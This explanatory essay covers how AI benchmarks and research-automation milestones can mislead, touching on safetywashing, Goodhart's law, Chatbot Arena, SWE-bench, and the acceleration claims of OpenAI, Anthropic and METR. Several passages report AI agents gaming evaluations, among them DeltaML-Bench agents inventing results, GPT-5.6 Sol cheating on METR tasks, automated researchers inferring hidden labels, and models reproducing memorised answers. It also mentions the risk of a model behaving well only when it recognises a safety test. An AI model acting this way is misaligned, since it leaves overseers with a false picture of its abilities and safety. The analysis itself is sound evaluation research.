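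How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what they want it to measure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term, the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) Brier score.

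Correlations from 26 models are quite uncertain. For Discrim-Eval's 33%, a rough 95% interval runs from about −6% to 64%. That interval treats the models as independent, but many came from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The very high and very low correlations are much more reliable than the exact boundary between good and bad benchmarks.

A more basic objection is that a model which makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it is more capable really is safer in that respect, so a high correlation with capability doesn't make the benchmark wrong. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that ordinary progress won't fix. That is a good reason to choose different research projects, but a company deciding whether to release a model still needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes.

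Researchers can also avoid much of the confusion by comparing methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues agree that this can work but found that researchers tend to stop following such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. Burns and colleagues built this kind of comparison into the PGR, since a larger student usually also has a higher ceiling. But the PGR still rose with the student's size on the language datasets and fell with it on chess, so it isn't completely independent of capability. Chen and colleagues also started every method for a given failure from the same model, but their capability check only rejected methods that made the model less capable. A method that improved the safety score by making the model more capable overall would have passed.

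The correlations in *Safetywashing* describe models from 2024 and earlier, and at least one of them may have changed since. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and that the company's more capable recent models are better aligned than Sonnet 5. Anthropic is describing its own models and used different tests, but its account is the opposite of what the 2024 sycophancy result would suggest, perhaps because developers now train specifically against sycophancy. Ren and colleagues recommended recalculating the correlations regularly as training methods change.

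## Automating AI research as a series of dated milestones

The Claude agents that looked for ways to reduce sycophancy and deception had a couple of days to raise a score. OpenAI and Anthropic are also working toward a much larger goal, which they call *recursive self-improvement* (RSI): an AI system that does AI research well enough to build its own successor. OpenAI has divided this goal into intermediate systems and set a date for each. Anthropic publishes figures for how much of its research its models already do.

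### Superalignment's four years

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Burns and colleagues' experiments with weak supervisors were part of this effort.

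OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The plan had a set date and budget but no test for whether the problem was solved, and outsiders could not track how much of the promised computing power the team received. OpenAI could therefore drop the plan after ten months without failing any test.

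### A research intern by September 2026

Sam Altman set the next deadlines in October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as saying it was plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first milestone. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including those that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

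The definition leaves out how often the system has to succeed. A system that finishes one such task in ten and a system that finishes nine in ten can both carry out research tasks in some sense. OpenAI published several measurements with the announcement, but no passing score to compare them with.

| Measure | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on coding agents | By mid-August, more than $600 a day for the median researcher, at public prices | Measures cost, not research |
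| Agents' running time | 3.1 eight-hour agent days for each human workday | Agents can run for hours and achieve little |
| Experiments per active experimenter | In August, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 | OpenAI also had much more computing power |
| Requests in a main technical help channel | Fewer during 2026 | Covers one kind of problem |
| Success on tasks that researchers gave to agents | Generally rose from January to July | An AI classifier judged the outcomes |

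The first two rows are easy to misread. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

The last row is closest to the definition. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person, and found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If $p$ is the share of these tasks that succeed, and $h$ is the share of the successes that involve an intervention, then agents succeed without help on

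$$p(1-h)$$

of them. Because $h$ is more than 0.5, this is less than half even if every task succeeds. With an invented success rate of 70% and an $h$ of 55%, it would be about 32%.

Needing correction doesn't disqualify the system as an intern, since the definition includes human direction and human interns need correcting too. A count of interventions also doesn't show whether each was a one-line clarification or a complete rescue. But eight hours is only one working day, and the definition includes tasks that take a few days. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably need more help with multi-day tasks.

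The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as it is in much research, where nobody knows for months whether an idea was any good. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, so success rates can rise partly because people learn what agents are good at. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Outsiders can't examine the tasks to judge whether his description or OpenAI's is better.

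OpenAI concedes much of this. It calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to lag behind them, because the work that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

Planning will matter more for the 2028 milestone. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. This is vaguer than its definition of the intern because it doesn't say how long or difficult the tasks are. OpenAI could still fix this before March 2028 by choosing a set of unseen research problems, a required success rate and a limit on human help.

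### When Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic instead published a number that it intends to keep updating, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and called the list a first attempt.

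Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains that, in Anthropic's terms, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* dates the starting figure of 1% to March, but the rise is steep either way. Claude also collaborated on about 90% of the work, meaning it did large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

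Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index is sensitive to how generous the ratings are because it counts everything above a threshold. If 26 of 100 equal pieces of work are above the threshold and another 20 are just below it, a slightly more generous rater could report 46% instead of 26% for the same work by Claude. Comparing February with August also requires the rater to apply the same standard to both months. Anthropic could test this by having people outside the company rate a random sample without seeing the models' ratings.

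Even a perfectly accurate share wouldn't tell us how much faster research is going. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if the work it leads wasn't slowing researchers down.

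### Research agents outside the companies

Independent researchers can test agents on published work. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model is given a paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one, because the agent knows what the answer should be.

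Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, asked agents to improve on published results. They started with about 380 papers that had public code and a clear metric, and kept 48 whose code people could get running. An agent's score is its percentage improvement over the paper's result,

$$S = 100 \times \frac{M_{\text{agent}} - M_{\text{paper}}}{M_{\text{paper}}},$$

with the sign reversed for measures such as error, where lower is better. An agent that raises accuracy on a car-recognition task from 76.72% to 78% scores about 1.7. A paper's result varies a little each time somebody trains the model, so a small improvement could just be luck.

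GPT-5's success rate depended heavily on its *harness*, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. With a standard harness, it succeeded in 9.4% of six-hour runs. With the researchers' own harness, which explores several solutions and goes back when one fails, it succeeded in 33.9%. That rose to 49.0% in twelve-hour runs, though GPT-5 had two attempts at each task instead of four.

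In the worst case, agents with the standard harness cheated in 47.9% of runs, for instance by inventing a result instead of training a model. Moukpe and colleagues detected no cheating with their own harness, but they didn't measure how often their checks missed it. They tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. The effect of the harness is more likely to last. A company could reach a milestone like the research intern partly by improving the software around a model it already has.

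Every DeltaML-Bench task comes with a question, a method and a number to beat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less help, providing the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please on a question they have already answered. Still, the agents failed to work out what would make a good answer, which is the part of research that OpenAI's definition of an intern leaves to people.

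### Whether research has sped up

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that doing so requires evidence from inside companies. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

The first attempts to measure this relied partly on asking staff. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusions. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

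In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97.

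METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It used Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
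|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, without AI assistance the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

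The ratio depends heavily on the rate of progress in the earlier period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example above was 13 points a year, 19 points would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and performance on these may be improving faster than on other tasks.

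Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they could be roughly right and still be consistent with a doubling of overall speed. If 55% of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the work as a whole becomes about twice as fast.

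Readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The risk of helping other developers go faster is a serious reason for secrecy if faster progress is dangerous, but it also makes the evidence harder to publish as it becomes more important.

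On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its doubling threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which explains that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's expected progress. There is a good case for using forecasts to give early warning, but outsiders are even less able to check a forecast about unreleased models than a measurement of existing ones.

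### What a deadline changes

Inside a company, a dated milestone gives managers a reason to assign people and computing power to one project instead of another. A team with a four-year goal has to defend its share of computing power every week, because it can quickly be moved to other uses. OpenAI reported that when it restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons in August 2026, the processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers found other uses for them, and increases elsewhere made up about 85% of the drop.

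Regular figures would help outsiders see whether the effort succeeds. Anthropic disclosed that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of its AI research compute, and 12% of the compute for research done by AI itself. When work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so the true safety shares may be higher. If OpenAI had published a similar figure for Superalignment every quarter, anyone could have compared it with the 20% of compute OpenAI had promised.

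A public date also lets people check whether the company met it. Altman announced his dates eleven months before the first one. By contrast, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's 30 November statement that it had postponed training its next model from November to January. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date, so outsiders could not confirm the delay. There is some reason to believe the claim, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share-offering documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

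A date is much less useful as a check if the company that set it also decides what counts as meeting it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI had an incentive to announce success on time because reaching the milestone was good news for the company. Anthropic has the opposite incentive with its threshold, since crossing it is a warning that may require a response under its safety policy. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed it, about four months before Anthropic said so. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, and the evidence was close enough to the threshold that people could honestly disagree about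 whether the models had crossed it.

Deadlines can also push a company to go faster than it thinks is safe. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI itself wrote that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely and that rapid RSI isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue, but it kept its March 2028 target. A milestone that included a safety test would at least make the company show that it had met both the capability and safety requirements before announcing success.

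Outside evaluators could do some of the grading. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed people from several organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. They could check how the company rates Claude's work but would still need permission to publish their findings.

Another possibility is to choose a measure that leaves less room for judgement. In November, OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its models had improved during pretraining and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development, as Zvi, in *AI #196*, notes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word or word fragment that actually comes next, its perplexity over $N$ of them is

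$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Measuring perplexity doesn't require anyone to judge whether Claude led a task or whether an intern needed too much help. But to compare results, companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text, divided into the same units. Perplexity during pretraining also would not measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, including much of what makes it useful as a research agent.

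## How a score stops tracking the goal

Suppose AI companies agreed to pace their work by perplexity. A company close to the limit would have a reason to improve its models in ways that perplexity doesn't reflect, such as more reinforcement learning, and perplexity would become a worse guide to what the models could do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which covers several different failures, and a remedy for one can fail to fix another.

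Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Winning partly by luck

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for quality and partly for errors that happened to help. Say a laboratory scores its research projects, and each score is

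$$S = X + Z,$$

where $X$ is the project's true value and $Z$ is independent noise. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a project scores 3, then $X$ and $Z$ add up to 3, and since they have the same distribution, neither deserves more of the credit. The expected true value is 1.5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a more general formula. With both means at zero, it is

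$$E[X \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the laboratory cut the variance of the noise to 0.25, a project that scored 3 would have an expected true value of 2.4.

The gap between score and true value also depends on how many projects the laboratory compares. With both variances back at 1, these are the averages for the top-scoring project.

| Projects compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap |
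|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The winner's true value goes up too, so the laboratory should still choose the project with the highest score. But it should expect a lower score if it measures that project again. For the best of 100 projects, a second score with fresh noise would average 1.77. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about their Claude agents' best methods.

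Noise can do more harm when it isn't normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower true values. In a simplified example, 99% of scores are exactly right and a software bug adds 10 points to the rest. A project that scores 3 almost certainly has a true value of 3, but a score of 10 almost certainly comes from the bug, so that project's true value is probably close to 0.

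### Pushing a measure too far

Gao and colleagues measured what happened as they optimised a language model's responses harder and harder against an imperfect reward model. Having people judge every response would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised responses against a small model and checked them with the large one.

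One of their methods was to generate $n$ responses and keep the one that the small model rated highest. As $n$ grew, the large model's score rose and then fell. The results fit the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. This is less of a leap than it sounds, since $d$ only goes from about 2.4 to 3.2, but it was a real prediction.

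Under the formula for normal noise, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so such noise can't explain the fall. The researchers think the fall is mostly due to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to cases unlike those where anyone checked the metric.

Their example is answer length. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer of $L$ hundred words has quality $L - 0.1L^2$. For answers of up to 100 words, this is almost the same as the straight line $0.9L$, so a reward model could easily learn that longer is better. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000, where the straight line predicts 9. In related experiments, the researchers saw models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

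Larger reward models and more training comparisons made the problem less severe. Because the experiment used the large reward model's scores as the truth, it left out the mistakes that human judges make. A model can learn to exploit those mistakes too.

*Causal* Goodhart can also involve length, but it doesn't need extreme values. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so picking the longest answers from a pile gives better ones on average. But length doesn't cause the quality, so instructing the model to write more may just add padding.

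Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. The AI equivalent is training a model on the answers to a test, which raises its score on those questions but may not make it much more capable.

### When somebody works against the measure

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In the traditional example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Wen and colleagues' automated researchers similarly used repeated submissions to work out the hidden labels. Gao and colleagues left this variant out of their 2022 analysis because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a safety test would be a more dangerous example.

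An adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms, so the categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both complaints are reasonable, but the distinctions are still useful in practice. For example, a laboratory can average out noise by adding test questions, but this won't help if somebody has the answers to all of them.

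### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which can also combine comparisons of robot policies.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. This is the same kind of selection as in the table of projects, but here a company chooses the winner from its own entries.

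The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could contribute to a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. A difference of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 21. But this doesn't answer the complaint that a company can pick whichever score came out higher. A 95% margin of 21 points means a standard error of about 11, so with 27 identical copies, the best score would average about 2 standard errors, or just over 20 points, above the true one.

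LMArena, which runs the site, puts the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. The two estimates are compatible because scores based on more votes contain less noise. Much larger claims deserve less weight. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

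New votes remove luck, but not the advantage a model gets from suiting the people who vote. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but that figure doesn't describe models trained specifically to do well on one of them, and the correlation is likely to break down for such models.

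Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena's September 2025 policy lets every company test several private versions and marks the published score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, but it doesn't address companies tuning their models to voters' tastes. That tuning also matters because, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues, votes on single responses seem to measure persuasiveness more than performance on long, consequential tasks.

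### Two coding benchmarks in one year

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each problem is a bug that someone has already fixed in a public project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI hired engineers to check 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

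The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

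- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details of the original repair. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for extra work. In one case, the original repair had dealt with three faults and the description covered only one of them.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

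Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, an honest score could not exceed 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI audited only the ones that o3 had trouble with. An audit like that is also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some original repairs or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter apparently drawn from the software's later release notes.

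Thirty-one problems are about 6% of the benchmark, as much as the whole improvement over those six months. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points models had gained from memory, and earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the audit doesn't prove it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, since a leaked test can make a company's rivals look better, but OpenAI also published the evidence against its own model.

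OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate check of the whole set and rates 15% to 24% of it unsolvable.

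The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents considered broken. The agents found only about 30 broken tasks whose tests accepted incomplete work. To pass the others, the model had to meet a requirement that it couldn't reasonably have inferred, or ignore a misleading description. It may have guessed correctly, remembered the answer or found it somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

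Broken tasks can make a score understate a model's ability if their tests are too strict, or overstate it if they are too lenient. Someone who subtracted 30% for broken tasks and treated 70% as a perfect score couldn't explain a model that scored 80%.

### One model, several scores

Even a sound set of tasks can produce very different scores depending on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games whose rules players must work out by trial and error. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

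Both scores are valid. The 62.7% is right for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can all use the same harness, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% better indicates what a customer with OpenAI's software could get out of Astra. A company that compared its own 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would mistake a difference in software for a difference in intelligence. GPT-5's results in DeltaML-Bench also depended on the harness.

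METR had a harder problem scoring another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated in some runs. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

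The upper figure of 270 hours is about 24 times the lower figure of 11.3 hours, partly because METR has too few very long tasks. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. The 270-hour figure therefore extrapolates far beyond the tasks and relies on successes that weren't genuine. The 11.3-hour figure is more sensible but could be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. METR could find out only by closing the loophole and running the task again.

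### Rankings that survived

ImageNet, one of the most heavily used benchmarks, held up surprisingly well despite the many ways a benchmark can go wrong. It is a collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers tested image classifiers on the same 50,000 of them. They could easily have ended up with models that worked well only on those photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet models on new photographs, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models ranked in largely the same order, and an extra point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one.

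The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If years of reuse had caused the fall, they should have lost the most, because researchers had developed them with the most knowledge of the old results. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder photographs. When they chose photographs whose labels more people agreed on, the average fall shrank to about 3 points, and with the clearest photographs accuracy rose by about 2 points.

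Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that reusing the test set did so little damage because researchers mostly pay attention to whether a model beats the best one so far. New records are rare, so researchers learn little about the test set from most submissions.

Some arithmetic makes this clearer. If $N$ is the number of different models that researchers could end up submitting, given everything the test might tell them, then with 95% probability every one of those models' measured accuracy on $n$ examples is within

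$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. Take 1,000 submissions to a test with 50,000 examples. If researchers learn one yes-or-no answer from every submission and act on all of them, $N$ is about $2^{1000}$ and the limit is 8.3 percentage points. If the answer is only "was this a new record?", and there are at most 10 records, $N$ falls to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ and the limit to 2.5 points. These are worst cases, and the real errors would normally be much smaller.

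Hardt, Recht and others gave a second reason in 2019. Good image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so a batch of unusually easy photographs raises all their scores together and leaves the differences between them mostly intact.

This is good evidence that a benchmark can mismeasure how accurate models are and still identify the best one. It applies less well to SWE-bench, because language models learn from huge amounts of public text that may include the answers, whereas ImageNet researchers didn't train their models on the test photographs. If one company's data contain more of the answers than another's, the ranking changes too. Hardt's argument also doesn't cover agents like Wen's, which used every score they could get and not just the record-setting ones.

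Rankings also aren't enough for every decision. A researcher choosing between two training methods only needs to know which is better, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often it fails. An error of 11 points could change the company's decision.

### Four faults and what it costs to fix them

When people call a benchmark "broken" or "gamed", they could mean any of four faults. Each has its own remedy.

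| Fault | Typical sign | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken test items | Correct work fails, or incomplete work passes | Audit the items | Experts' time |
| Leaked answers | Models know details that they couldn't have inferred | Keep the test private | Outsiders can't inspect or repeat it |
| Overfitting | Scores fall on new items of equal difficulty | Write fresh tasks | Somebody has to keep writing them |
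| A task that never represented the goal | Scores hold up on new items, but nothing useful improves | Choose a different task | Earlier results lose much of their value |

Auditing even a small benchmark takes a lot of work. Six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews, on a benchmark where three experts had already checked each problem once. AI agents can now do some of this work, although in the second audit they were less likely than people to label a task as broken.

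Private tests protect the answers but create a conflict between two uses of a benchmark. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 possible failures. One of the score's five parts is *longevity*, how well a benchmark resists losing its value over time.

A benchmark's score depends on how much its precautions reduce the risk of each failure, which is the failure's severity multiplied by its likelihood. The likelihood starts at 1. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. A benchmark that restricts this cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. The final scores run from 0 to 100.

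| Benchmark | Longevity |
|---|---|
| AILuminate, a safety test with a private evaluator | 75 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 |
| GPQA | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 |

The two versions of ARC-AGI make the most useful comparison, because their puzzles are of the same kind and they differ mainly in who can see them. The low scores aren't necessarily a criticism, because academic researchers usually publish their data so that others can reproduce the results and see which questions a model gets wrong. A private test makes both much harder. McGregor and colleagues accept that a public benchmark may advance research faster, and recommend secrecy mainly for benchmarks used for real-world decisions.

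Their numbers are expert judgements. When five of the authors independently scored one benchmark, they reached only moderate agreement. One author also worked on AILuminate, which ranked highest. The team looked for evidence that benchmarks with high longevity scores take longer to saturate, but had only seven suitable benchmarks, too few to draw a conclusion.

Keeping a test private also doesn't fix its other faults. If the questions are bad, fewer people can find out. Developers can still overfit to the test if they can submit repeatedly, as Wen's agents did. Limiting submissions helps, but it also slows down honest researchers who would have learned from the results.

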